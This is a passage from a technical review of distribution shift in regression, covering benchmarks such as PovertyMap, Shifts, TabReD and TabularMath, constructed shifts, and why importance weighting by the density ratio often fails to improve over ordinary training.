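| *SustainBench* | 86,936 locations in 48 countries | unseen | squared correlation |

Scores from different rows are not comparable because they use different metrics. A mean absolute error of 0.504 cannot be converted into a correlation, which ignores constant offsets. An overall correlation, squared or not, cannot replace the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

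Even on the original folds, results for the same method vary between papers. Koh and colleagues report a main score of 0.45 for ERM, while Eyre and colleagues report 0.497. That difference is about three times the 0.015 gain that Eyre and colleagues report for SpAR, so a new method's score needs to be compared with an ERM score from the same experiments. Methods can also differ in the data available to them. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled satellite images from the same countries, which ordinary training does not use.

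Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, used a mirror copy of the original data because they could not reach the official download host. For one fold, with its ten held-out countries pooled, the overall correlation was 0.868 in seen countries and 0.830 in unseen ones. The drop is about the same as the 0.04 that Koh and colleagues found, but both correlations are about 0.05 higher. The 0.830 is not an improvement on the 0.78 from Koh and colleagues, because it comes from one fold and a different set of countries.

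### Weather and ship power in Shifts

The PovertyMap folds mix survey years, so they do not measure the effect of temporal shift, but Zheng and colleagues showed that existing methods for predicting wealth from satellite images perform worse under it. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of large datasets with real shifts, includes a weather task in which both time and climate differ between training and test data.

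The task is to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground at a given place and time. The full dataset has 10 million records, spread evenly between September 2018 and September 2019, from tropical, dry, mild, snowy and polar climates. Kolesnikov (2023) describes the split in *Wild-Tab*, a benchmark made up entirely of tabular regression tasks. The records are first divided by time into training, validation and test sets, and the validation and test sets are then divided by climate into an in-distribution part and a shifted part. The training data come mostly from warmer regions, and the shifted parts include colder ones, so the distribution of the target changes along with that of the inputs.

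Kolesnikov trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, by ERM on 123 weather features. Its mean absolute error was 1.35 °C in-distribution and 1.74 °C on the shifted test set, an increase of 29%. This may overstate the effect of the shift. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) found that the in-distribution part of the weather data has time-based leakage, meaning that training records contain information about test records, as can happen when two readings are taken close together in time. Leakage makes the in-distribution error too low and the increase too large.

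Shifts also scores models by the area under an error-retention curve, which combines accuracy with uncertainty. The model gives each prediction an uncertainty. The evaluator then replaces predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average error after each replacement. Suppose four predictions have squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 1, which average 3. If the worst prediction has the highest uncertainty, the first replacement cuts the average to 0.75. If it has the lowest, the first replacement cuts the average only to 2.75, and the large error stays until the end. The second curve has a much larger area under it, although the predictions are equally accurate. A model can therefore improve this score without making any prediction more accurate, so a better score does not show that its temperature forecasts hold up better under shift.

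A later release of Shifts added a task about cargo ships. The model predicts a ship's power use from ten inputs describing the weather and the ship's operation. Sensors recorded these inputs every minute over four years. The task has a real and a synthetic version, and the data is split by time and wind speed. The official test sets are not freely available to download, so researchers have used substitutes. Kolesnikov re-split the public data, and *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) used the shifted development set as its test set. Neither set of results can be compared with official scores.

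On Kolesnikov's split, the mean absolute error of ERM rose by 7% under shift on the synthetic data, from 875 to 933 kW, and by 58% on the real data, from 996 to about 1,580 kW. The real validation data did not show this rise, as the error was 1,002 kW on the in-distribution set and 628 kW on the shifted set. Kolesnikov chose the model's settings by their error on the shifted validation set, which favours that set, but a choice among 20 settings is unlikely to explain so large a difference. More likely, power was easier to predict in the shifted validation conditions, perhaps because the ships were using less of it and errors in kilowatts were smaller as a result.

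Comparing errors on two different test sets can mislead. For the ship data, such a comparison of the validation results would imply that the shift improved the model. Training a second model partly on data from the shifted conditions, as was done for PovertyMap, would separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test set.

### Tabular data split by time

Most tabular benchmarks ignore time. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and set aside those with leakage or other problems. Of the rest, 53 were collected over a period and so could have drifted, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for drift. Researchers usually split such data at random, which puts rows from the same day in both the training and the test set.

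TabReD is their replacement, with eight datasets from industry. In each one the validation period follows the training period and the test period comes last. Five of the tasks are regression, and their score is root mean squared error:

- the price of homes in Moscow
- the time a restaurant takes to cook an order
- the time a courier takes to deliver groceries
- driving time per kilometre
- air temperature, in a larger dataset resembling the one in Shifts

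Rubachev and colleagues tested the effect of splitting by time by making three time-based splits of each dataset and three random splits of the same sizes. They trained four kinds of model on each split, with 15 random initialisations. Performance was generally worse on the later data than on random test sets, and it varied more between initialisations, especially for home prices and delivery times.

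The type of split also affected how models compared. In four of the five regression tasks, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, had a larger lead over neural networks on random splits than on time-based ones. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that the trees may be less robust to shift and may gain more from leakage. Random splits can therefore overstate a model's advantage on future data.

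Retrieval models, which base a prediction on similar rows in the training set, had done well on earlier benchmarks, but they too did worse on TabReD. Their average rank, which includes the three classification tasks, was below that of a plain MLP. This may be because old rows are less useful for predicting new ones, though the researchers also suspect that the datasets' many noisy and overlapping features contribute.

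The way error changes over time varies between datasets. It grew over the test period for home prices, while for cooking times it jumped at certain hours of the day. On a loan-default task, which is classification, performance improved as the data moved further from the training period. Rubachev and colleagues point out that the shift could still have been harmful. The outcomes may have become less noisy and so easier to predict, and a model trained on later data would have done better still.

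The time-based split also does not specify how to divide the earlier data into training and validation sets. A validation set from the last few months resembles the test period more closely, but it removes the most recent examples from training. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares several ways to make this division on TabReD.

### Which kind of shift, and which kind of task

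None of these scores shows whether p(x) or p(y | x) has changed. WhyShift (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of natural shifts in five tabular datasets, separates the two and finds that changes in p(y | x) predominate. It divides each loss of accuracy into two parts. The first is the loss on inputs common to both distributions, which can only come from a change in p(y | x). The paper attributes the rest to the change in p(x).

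This finding matters for methods that weight examples by the density ratio, since they assume that p(y | x) stays fixed. But all the WhyShift tasks are classification, such as predicting whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. For regression, the results from the ecosystem measurements by Fries and colleagues were more mixed, since the size of the change in p(y | x) depended on the split. Whether a shift appears in p(x) or p(y | x) also depends on the choice of inputs. For example, the home-price data in TabReD include economic indicators at the time of sale, so a change in the economy is partly a change in p(x).

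Other well-known suites have no regression tasks either. TableShift's 15 tabular tasks and Wild-Time's five datasets with shifts over time are all for classification. Wild-Time reports an average performance drop of 20%, but this is not an estimate for regression.

### Tabular foundation models

Recent tests include tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. These models take a new table's training rows as part of their input and predict the test rows without changing their weights. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of them with eight other models on 142 datasets, using random, temporal and grouped splits. A grouped split puts all rows from one source, such as a hospital or a country, in either the training set or the test set, so every source in the test set is new. The foundation models were competitive on temporal splits with up to 100,000 training rows,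 but tree-based models and conventional networks did better on grouped splits.

These conclusions cover classification and regression together, so the same ranking may not hold for regression alone. They also rank models relative to one another under a given split, so a model could rank first on temporal data and still lose much of its accuracy to the shift.

*TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a foundation model, separates regression from classification. Its benchmark of large datasets has four regression tasks, on retail sales, weather, food delivery and online prices, each with a test period that follows the training period. The classification datasets all have random splits. TabPFN-3 had the best average rank in classification, but that result involves no shift. Any difference between its classification and regression results could come from the type of task or the type of split.

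Four datasets are also too few to show with confidence that one model is better than another. Even if one model had the lower error on all four, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

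## Benchmarks with constructed shifts

When accuracy drops on new countries or later months, the size of the drop rarely shows which of many possible causes is responsible. Researchers therefore also construct shifts by choosing or creating the difference between the training and test data, then measure how much the error grows. They have more control in some benchmarks than in others. Recolouring an image changes only the input, but holding out a group of examples can change several things at once.

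### Colour tied to rotation

*C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang et al., 2022) introduced RCF-MNIST, a regression dataset in which colour is a misleading cue. The inputs are small pictures of clothing, rotated and coloured, and the target is the angle of rotation, rescaled to a value g between 0 and 1. In training, 80% of the pictures have a red intensity of g and a blue intensity of 1 − g, so the colour turns from blue to red as the angle grows. The other 20% have the two intensities swapped. The test set reverses the 80/20 proportions, creating a subpopulation shift.

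For a picture with red intensity r, the angle is r four times in five and 1 − r otherwise, so a model that used only the colour would minimise squared loss by predicting 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r). If the angles are spread evenly, its root mean squared error would be 0.23 in-distribution and 0.42 on the test set, compared with 0.29 for always predicting 0.5. Yao and colleagues trained a network with ERM and measured an error of 0.111 without the shift and 0.162 with it. The network must have used the clothing as well as the colour, since its in-distribution error was about half that of the best colour-only model, but the reversal still raised its error by 46%.

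The relation between picture and angle stays almost the same. A shoe's angle is visible in the picture, so a correct prediction does not need the colour. But a symmetrical bag might look the same at two angles, and then the best prediction depends on the colour rule.

Yao and colleagues also used three datasets in which they chose only the split:

- Crime has statistics on communities as inputs and violent crimes per 100,000 people as the target value. The test communities are in states absent from training.
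- SkillCraft describes players of the video game StarCraft II. The target value is the average delay, in milliseconds, before a player's first action when attention moves to a new part of the game. The domains are leagues, which group players by skill.
- The drug-target dataset asks how strongly a drug interacts with a protein (the "target" in its name). The training data come from 2013–2018 and the test data from 2019–2020.

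These are domain shifts like the one in PovertyMap, and their causes are just as uncertain. In SkillCraft, better players probably react faster, so the distribution of target values is likely to differ between leagues, as the inputs do. ERM's error averaged 5.9 across leagues and reached 10.2 in the worst one. That league may differ from the training leagues, or its players may be less predictable.

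### Materials with a known physical law

Yuan and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by computing the target values in a simulation. Each input is a square block of elastic material, described by a grid of 28 by 28 stiffness values. The target value is the change in strain energy, the energy stored in the block, when the simulation stretches it by half its width in both directions. They made the blocks from images of handwritten digits, turning the brightness b of each pixel, from 0 to 255, into a stiffness

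E = 1 + (s − 1) b/255

The background has a stiffness of 1, and the brightest parts of the digit have a stiffness of s. The training blocks have s = 100 or 90, and the covariate-shift test sets have s = 75 or 50. Even at 50, the digit is so much stiffer than its surroundings that it barely deforms, and the distribution of energies hardly changes. Yuan and colleagues also lowered s to 25 or 10, where the digit itself deforms and the energies change too. They call this mechanism shift. They repeated everything with handwritten letters.

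The table gives the root mean squared error of an MLP and a convolutional network trained with ERM. The convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole grid. Each prediction is the average of the outputs of 15 networks.

| s at test time | Digits, MLP | Digits, convolutional | Letters, MLP | Letters, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 55.5 | 22.5 | 87.2 | 80.8 |
| 50 | 92.5 | 35.8 | 167.6 | 162.5 |
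| 25 | 110.2 | 42.9 | 206.0 | 216.0 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 31.2 | 163.7 | 223.0 |

The MLP for digits had an error of 20.9 on validation blocks with the same values of s as the training blocks. At s = 50, its error was twice that of always predicting the mean energy of the training blocks. That baseline would have an error of roughly 46, because the energies of the training blocks have a standard deviation of about 46.

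In three of the four columns, the error falls again between s = 25 and s = 10, although the inputs have moved further from the training data. The true energies also change in this range and may have moved towards the incorrect predictions, which would reduce the error.

By the standard definition, mechanism shift is a covariate shift. The simulation applies the same equations to every block, and the stiffness values fully determine the energy, so p(y | x) is the same for every s. The test inputs reach a different part of the function. The training and test blocks barely overlap: a typical training block contains points with a stiffness near 90 or 100, while no point in a test block with s = 50 exceeds 50. The density ratio is infinite for such test blocks, and no weighting of the training blocks can make them resemble the test set.

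A third experiment, on sampling bias, keeps the overlap. Here s is always 100, and Yuan and colleagues choose blocks with probability proportional to

|r|^(−5 |ỹ − sign(r) Ṽ|)

where ỹ is the energy and Ṽ the total stiffness, both in standard deviations from their means. With r = 15, a block with ỹ = 1 and Ṽ = 1 is about 760,000 times as likely to enter the data as one with ỹ = 1 and Ṽ = 0. A negative r favours blocks whose total stiffness and energy lie on opposite sides of their means. The training set has 9,800 blocks chosen with r = 15 and 200 with r = −2. The test sets use r = −5, r = −10 and r = 1, which gives every block the same chance. Since the formula is known, so is the density ratio, which makes this a useful setting for checking methods that must estimate it.

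### Separating three shifts in depth estimation

Albanis, Zioulis and colleagues (2021), in *A benchmark with decomposed distribution shifts for 360 monocular depth estimation*, tried to give each kind of shift its own test set. The input is a panoramic colour image that they rendered from a 3D scan of a building, and the target is the distance from the camera to the visible surface at each pixel. All the training scenes are homes.

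The covariate shift test uses the ordinary test scenes, rendered again with a different camera colour response. The target shift test uses homes from another collection of scans, where the distribution of distances differs. The conditional shift test uses supermarkets, garages, unfinished buildings and other scenes from that collection. Two more tests combine the new colours with each of the other two changes. The table shows the weighted root mean squared error of a standard network trained with and without augmentation, which here means random changes to brightness, contrast and hue.

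| Test set | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test homes | 0.452 | 0.433 |
| New colours | 0.546 | 0.469 |
| New distances | 0.472 | 0.458 |
| New kinds of building | 0.617 | 0.601 |
| New colours and distances | 0.545 | 0.475 |
| New colours and kinds of building | 0.737 | 0.624 |

Augmentation cut the error by 13–15% where the colours had changed and by only 3–4% elsewhere. On a dataset that mixed all these changes, a developer would see one moderate improvement and could not tell which changes augmentation had helped with.

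The effects are not additive. New colours alone raised the error by 0.094 and new kinds of building by 0.165, but together they raised it by 0.285, slightly more than the sum of 0.259. Combining new colours with new distances did not increase the error beyond that of new colours alone, but it lowered the share of pixels whose predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, from 83.5% to 79.4%.

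Only the colour test set fully isolates its cause, because it shows the same rooms at the same distances. The other two contain different buildings. The change to supermarkets and garages affects p(x) as well as the relation between image and depth, since a supermarket aisle is an unfamiliar image even if its colours are ordinary. Albanis and colleagues classify it as a shift in that relation, on the grounds that the distributions of colours and distances stay similar.

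### The Deep Spurious Regression suite

The 2026 suite from Xu and colleagues constructs shifts mainly by selecting examples from existing data. In each training set, a spurious attribute is correlated with certain target values, and some combinations of the two are rare or absent. The test set is supposed to contain all combinations in equal proportions.

| Dataset | Input | Target value | Spurious attribute | Training examples |
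|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | photograph of a face | age, 1 to 116 years | ethnic group (5) | 17,620 |
| SkyFinder | outdoor webcam image | temperature, −27 to 50 °C | camera (47) | 64,945 |
| PovertyMap | satellite image | wealth index, −1.1 to 2.5 | country (20) | 6,034 |
| CodeNet | source code of a program | running time, 0 to 1,000 ms | programming language (13) | 19,500 |

The attributes are very unevenly represented in the image datasets. One SkyFinder camera supplies 3,464 training images and another only 14. Xu and colleagues describe the UTKFace and CodeNet test sets as uniform, but the SkyFinder and PovertyMap test sets only as more uniform.

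CodeNet has 1,500 training programs in each language. Their running times follow a bell curve, while those of the test programs are spread evenly. If the curve were the same for every language, the language would carry no information about running time, and the shift would change the distribution of target values without involving a spurious correlation.

To report results, Xu and colleagues count the training examples for each pair of target-value bin and attribute. In SkyFinder, for instance, one pair might be all images from one camera at around 20 °C. A pair is many-shot if it has more than 100 training examples, medium-shot if it has 20 to 100, few-shot if it has fewer than 20, and zero-shot if it has none. These are the mean absolute errors of ERM in each region, with a fifth, artificial dataset of rotated digits in the last row:

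| Dataset | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (years) | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| SkyFinder (°C) | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| PovertyMap (index) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| CodeNet (ms) | 165 | 269 | 530 | – |
| Rotated digits (degrees) | 7.5 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 13.5 |

On the first four datasets, the error grows steadily as examples become scarcer. But on the rotated digits, the error is larger in the medium-shot region than in the zero-shot region. In this dataset, the digit "2" appears on four background colours, and each colour has 450 training images in its own 45-degree range but only 150 across the other 135 degrees.

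The number of training examples for a combination does not measure how far it lies from the familiar range. When Xu and colleagues compared naming digits with predicting angles, regression error rose smoothly with that distance, while classification was almost all-or-nothing. An angle just outside a colour's usual range may therefore be easy to predict even with no training examples.

The suite also reports the worst pair within each region, and these scores are fragile. For zero-shot pairs in UTKFace, ERM's worst mean absolute error is 73.56 years, and the geometric mean of the errors in the worst pair is also 73.56. The two means are equal only when all the errors are equal, which suggests that the pair contains a single photograph. The same match occurs in all four regions of PovertyMap.

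Xu and colleagues deleted some age ranges from the UTKFace training set to isolate the effect of missing target values. The error of ERM was 10.1 years for ages that remained, 13.5 in the gaps between them and 25.7 outside their range. These errors are for different ages, so a cleaner test would compare the error on the same ages before and after the deletion. Each of the three methods also had the same overall error here as in another experiment that used a tenth of the training images, so the deletions may not have been the only change.

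Whether these attributes are spurious depends on the test set. A camera in a cold place records low temperatures, so recognising the camera may help a model predict the temperature in that camera's future images. Recognising the camera becomes misleading when the test set contains unusually many warm days from that place, as a balanced test set does. In RCF-MNIST, by contrast, colour is related to rotation only because the dataset's creators linked them.

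### Exact answers beyond the training range

In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built regression tasks whose target values have no noise. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, and 14 from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each problem, the language model GPT-5 wrote one program to generate new inputs and another to compute the answers. One illustration is the rule p(1 − d)(1 + t), by which an item with a price p of $125, a discount d of 20% and a tax rate t of 8% costs $108. A tabular model receives only the rows of numbers and has to predict the answers for new rows.

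The shifted split sorts the rows by target value and holds out the highest fifth. With 128 rows, a model trains on 102 and predicts 26. On the GSM8K tasks, 96.2% of the held-out answers exceed every answer in training, although in 82.3% of the held-out rows every main input is within its training range. Because the inputs determine the answer, p(y | x) does not change, so this is a covariate shift and, if there is no noise, also a target shift. The density ratio is infinite for nearly all test rows.

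Cheng and colleagues scored each task by R² and by the share of predictions that are correct after rounding to a whole number. The two scores can differ sharply. If the targets have a standard deviation of 50 and every prediction is exactly 1 too high, R² is 0.9996 but no prediction is correct.

The best tabular method was TabPFN v2.5, an earlier model in the same series as TabPFN-3. On the GSM8K tasks with 128 rows, its median R² was 0.999 on a random split and 0.76 on the shifted one. Its share of correct answers fell from 39.5% to 7.8%, and in 70 of the 100 tasks it got none right beyond the training range. With 2,048 rows, the share rose to 62.0% on the random split but only to 8.2% on the shifted one. Tree-based models cannot predict above the largest target value in training, and they got at most 0.2% right.

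The training rows usually contained enough information to predict the shifted answers. PySR, a program that searches for a formula built from simple arithmetic operations, got 76.1% of the shifted answers right and solved 72 of the 100 tasks completely. On the 14 tasks with a linear rule, ordinary least squares got every shifted answer right, while TabPFN v2.5 got 33.5% right.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the foundation model lacks the right inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for certain kinds of function. The evidence supports this, with two qualifications. First, PySR and least squares used only the main inputs, while TabPFN v2.5 also received derived columns, such as the sign and parity of each number, for an average total of 45 columns. Second, rounding to a whole number requires a smaller relative error for larger answers, below 0.01% for an answer near 5,000 but only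 below 1% for one near 50. Some of the fall to 7.8% may therefore come from the size of the answers rather than from extrapolation.

Exact answers matter for tables that follow a fixed rule, such as prices or taxes. Most regression data are too noisy for any method to predict exactly, so the fall in R² is the more relevant result for them.

### From constructed shifts to natural ones

The person who builds a shift also decides how strong it is. In RCF-MNIST, the colour matches the angle in 80% of the training pictures, and a model that used only the colour would have an error of 0.23 in-distribution and 0.42 at test time. If the colour matched in all the training pictures and the test set reversed every colour, the same model's errors would be 0 and 0.58. The measured increase of 46% therefore depends on this design and is not an estimate of the damage that misleading features do elsewhere.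 Such a dataset also cannot show how common these features are in satellite images or medical records.

Methods can also rank differently on constructed and natural shifts. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the target value is the same in every domain, beat ERM on RCF-MNIST but had a lower worst-group correlation on PovertyMap (0.43 against 0.50). Only colour changes in RCF-MNIST, whereas a new country in PovertyMap can change the landscape, the distribution of wealth and what a metal roof indicates about wealth, all at once. The depth results show that the combined effect of two changes cannot always be predicted from their separate effects.

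Constructed shifts reveal more about mechanisms than natural shifts do. If a method should work by removing the influence of colour, a test that changes only the colour can show whether it does. Researchers can run the same kind of test on natural data when they suspect a particular cause. For example, they could recolour the satellite images of countries in the training set to match those of a new country. The rise in error would show how sensitive the model is to colour, although the effect could differ when the landscape changes too.

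## Weighting training examples by the density ratio

In the sampling-bias test by Yuan and colleagues, some elastic blocks are rare in training but common at test time, and a known formula gives each block's chance of entering the data. One possible remedy is importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed for covariate shift in 2000. It would make the rare blocks count more during training. The method is based on an exact identity, but this does not guarantee that a weighted network will predict better than an unweighted one.

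### From test risk to weighted training risk

Take a prediction function f, fixed in advance, and let ℓ(x) be its expected loss at x, averaged over the values of y that can occur there. The test risk is the average of ℓ(x) over the test inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) turns it into an average over the training inputs:

R_test(f) = ∫ p_test(x) ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p_train(x) w(x) ℓ(x) dx = E_train[w(x) L(f(x), y)]

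Here w(x) is again the density ratio. The weighted average (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test risk, even though every example in it comes from the training distribution. Weighted training picks the parameters that minimise this average.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) states that the shift must be a covariate shift, so that ℓ(x) is the same function in both distributions. If the relation between x and y also changes, the weighted average estimates the risk for test inputs combined with the training relation. For example, if metal roofs indicate poverty in the test country but not in the training data, weighting would fit the training relation more closely to the test country's inputs, even though that relation is wrong there.

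The training support must also contain the test support, because no choice of weights can account for test inputs that never occur in training. The training data can include inputs that never occur at test time, since these get a weight of zero.

Finally, the identity uses the true ratio, which researchers nearly always have to estimate.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

One could estimate the two densities separately and divide, but *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) notes that this is much harder than estimating the ratio directly when there are many inputs. A common direct method uses a classifier. Pool the training inputs with a set of unlabelled test inputs, and train the classifier to output c(x), the probability that x came from the test set. If the two sets are equally large, Bayes' rule gives

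w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

a step that *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023) sets out in full. If the sets differ in size, the right-hand side needs multiplying by n_train/n_test. The method requires no test values of y.

Suppose the training and test sets each have 100 inputs. In the training set, x = 1 for 90 inputs and x = 2 for 10. In the test set, x = 1 for 10 inputs and x = 2 for 90. Then c(1) is 0.1 and c(2) is 0.9, so the density ratios are 1/9 and 9.

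The formula magnifies errors when c(x) is close to 1. A probability of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, and 0.995 gives 199. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) reports that even with a single input, the estimated ratios followed the general trend but had high variance.

### A worked example

Keep those two distributions, and let y = x² exactly. The model is a straight line through the origin, f(x) = ax, so it cannot fit both points. Ordinary training minimises

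0.9(a − 1)² + 0.1(2a − 4)²

which gives a = 1.31. At x = 2 the model predicts 2.62 instead of 4, and since 90% of test inputs are there, the mean squared test error is 1.73. Weights of 1/9 and 9 change the sum to 0.1(a − 1)² + 0.9(2a − 4)², which is exactly the test error. Its minimum is at a = 1.97, where the test error is 0.10. The improvement comes at the expense of x = 1, where the prediction is now almost twice the true value, and the training error rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

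Weighting also leaves the fit dependent on fewer examples. The effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals n when all the weights are equal. With 90 weights of 1/9 and 10 weights of 9, it is 100²/811, or about 12. Averages over the weighted sample are therefore about as noisy as averages over 12 ordinary examples.

This is only a rough guide for other quantities. If the values of y had noise with variance 1, weighting would triple the variance of the slope rather than multiply it by eight, because the examples at x = 2 already determine much of the slope. That would add about 0.06 to the expected test error, far less than the 1.64 that weighting removes.

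A compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1:

| Power | Slope a | Test error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1.31 | 1.73 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.21 | 36 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 1.97 | 0.10 | 12 |

Weighting by the square root of the density ratio achieves most of the improvement from full weighting here, with three times the effective sample size. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that full weighting can be unstable in finite samples. Analysts usually pick a single power of the ratio by weighted cross-validation or a similar criterion, which ignores uncertainty about how much to correct. The paper averages over models instead.

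### When the model can fit everything

If the model also has a squared term, so that f(x) = ax + bx², then a = 0 and b = 1 fits every example perfectly, and these values minimize the weighted loss for any positive weights. The weights affected the straight line only because it could not fit every example.

In large samples, weights also make little difference to the fit whenever the model contains the true relation. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces this result to Shimodaira, who showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal in this case. In small, noisy samples, weights still change the fit, but often make it worse. When a linear model is correct and the noise is equal everywhere, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased linear estimate, by the Gauss–Markov theorem, so weighting can only add to the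 excess error. Weighting by the density ratio would therefore not have helped in the two-input example of spectral inflation.

Weighting has a further problem with large neural networks, which can often fit the training values exactly, including the noise. The weighted training loss is then zero whatever the weights. Many functions have zero loss, and the identity does not help choose among them, because it applies to a function fixed in advance and these functions depend on the training examples. The training algorithm selects one of them, and it may arrive at the same function with or without weights.

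### The theorem on generalised reweighting

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that this happens under certain conditions. They consider any method that gives each example a weight at every training step and then takes a step to reduce the weighted loss. The weights may be fixed, like density ratios, or may change during training, as in Group DRO. For a linear model, f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, the premises are:

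1. The loss is the squared loss, with no penalty on the parameters.
2. The training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This needs at least as many parameters as examples, and it makes an exact fit possible.
3. The weighted and unweighted models start from the same parameters and train by gradient descent with small enough steps.
4. Each example's weight settles down to a positive limit. (A weight of zero would amount to deleting the example.)
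5. Training continues indefinitely.

Both models then converge to the same parameters. The reason is that each step changes θ by

−η Σ qᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size and qᵢ the weight. This is always a combination of the training inputs, and only one point reachable by such combinations fits all the examples.

For instance, let the training examples be x₁ = (1, 0, 0) with y₁ = 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with y₂ = 2. Any θ fits both exactly if its first entry is 1 and its other two entries add up to 2. But training on x₂ always changes the second and third entries by equal amounts, so training from zero ends at (1, 1, 1). The weights affect only how quickly each entry gets there.

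Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues suggest new loss functions as one way forward, and in linear classification a suitable loss does make the final model depend on the weights. This is harder in linear regression, because any loss that depends on the parameters only through the predictions also moves θ by combinations of the training inputs. An absolute loss would therefore lead to the same exact fit, and a new loss would have to prevent that fit for the weights to affect the final model.

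The version for neural networks needs more assumptions. The network is fully connected, and its width grows without limit. Its activation function has a smoothly changing derivative everywhere, which rules out ReLU. The last layer's weights start at zero, and all inputs have length at most 1. The gradients of the network's outputs at the training inputs must be linearly independent, whereas the earlier version required this of the inputs. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the long-run difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions is at most a constant times width^(−1/4) at any test input of length at most 1.

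The proof works because the parameters of a very wide network hardly change during training, so the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this may not describe ordinary networks, whose internal features can change a lot during training. Under its assumptions, the theorem holds at every test input, whether or not the weights are correct, so even knowing the exact density ratio would not help.

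### Stopping short of an exact fit

In his 2025 thesis, *Contextures*, Zhai restates the theorem for covariate shift and lists the ways to avoid its conclusion: early stopping, strong regularisation, or adding or deleting training examples. The first two keep the model from fitting the training data exactly.

Reweighting works with early stopping because the weights change the speed of learning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. They also show that, in a simplified network, weights can equalise the rates of learning without changing the final solution. This analysis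 uses squared loss but still concerns classification, so it suggests that weights also change the speed of learning in regression, but not when to stop training.

In the three-parameter example, adding a regularisation penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the weighted squared loss, (1/2) Σ qᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², makes the first entry of θ end at q₁/(q₁ + μ) instead of 1. With μ = 0.1, the entry ends at 0.9 if the example's weight q₁ is 0.9 and at 0.5 if q₁ is 0.1. With μ = 0.001, the weight matters much less, and the two results are 0.999 and 0.990.

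Zhai and colleagues proved a general version for wide networks. If regularised training ends with a training loss below ε, the predictions differ from those of the unregularised, unweighted network by at most a constant times √ε. They conclude that a penalty large enough to help must noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

That is less of a sacrifice in regression than it might appear. Since ε refers to a squared error, √ε is on the scale of the typical training residual. When the target values are noisy, as wealth indices are, a good model should leave residuals about as large as the noise, whereas an exact fit would reproduce the noise. A penalty that improves accuracy by keeping the model from fitting noise may therefore also let the weights affect the fitted model. The theorem allows for this but does not show that the weights will then reduce the test error. Zhai and colleagues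 cite large comparisons in which weighting methods did not significantly beat ERM on real applications, even with early stopping.

### Experiments on image and text classification

Much of the direct evidence that weights lose their effect comes from classification. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, about the same as the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting points.

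L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Flipping 5% of the labels made no difference, because the network could still fit them all. Removing some examples from one class did change the predictions, as expected, since the theorem requires every weight to stay positive.

The weights' effect took a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually train BERT on such tasks for three or four passes, so weights may still matter in much ordinary practice. The timing may differ in regression because the losses behave differently. A classifier's usual loss never reaches zero, so its parameters keep changing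 long after it labels every training example correctly. Squared loss reaches zero at an exact fit, and training stops there.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with 500 passes and three random starting points per setting. The weights no longer had an effect after about 230 passes. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect, but made no difference when the training classes were unequal in size. Dropout did not restore it.

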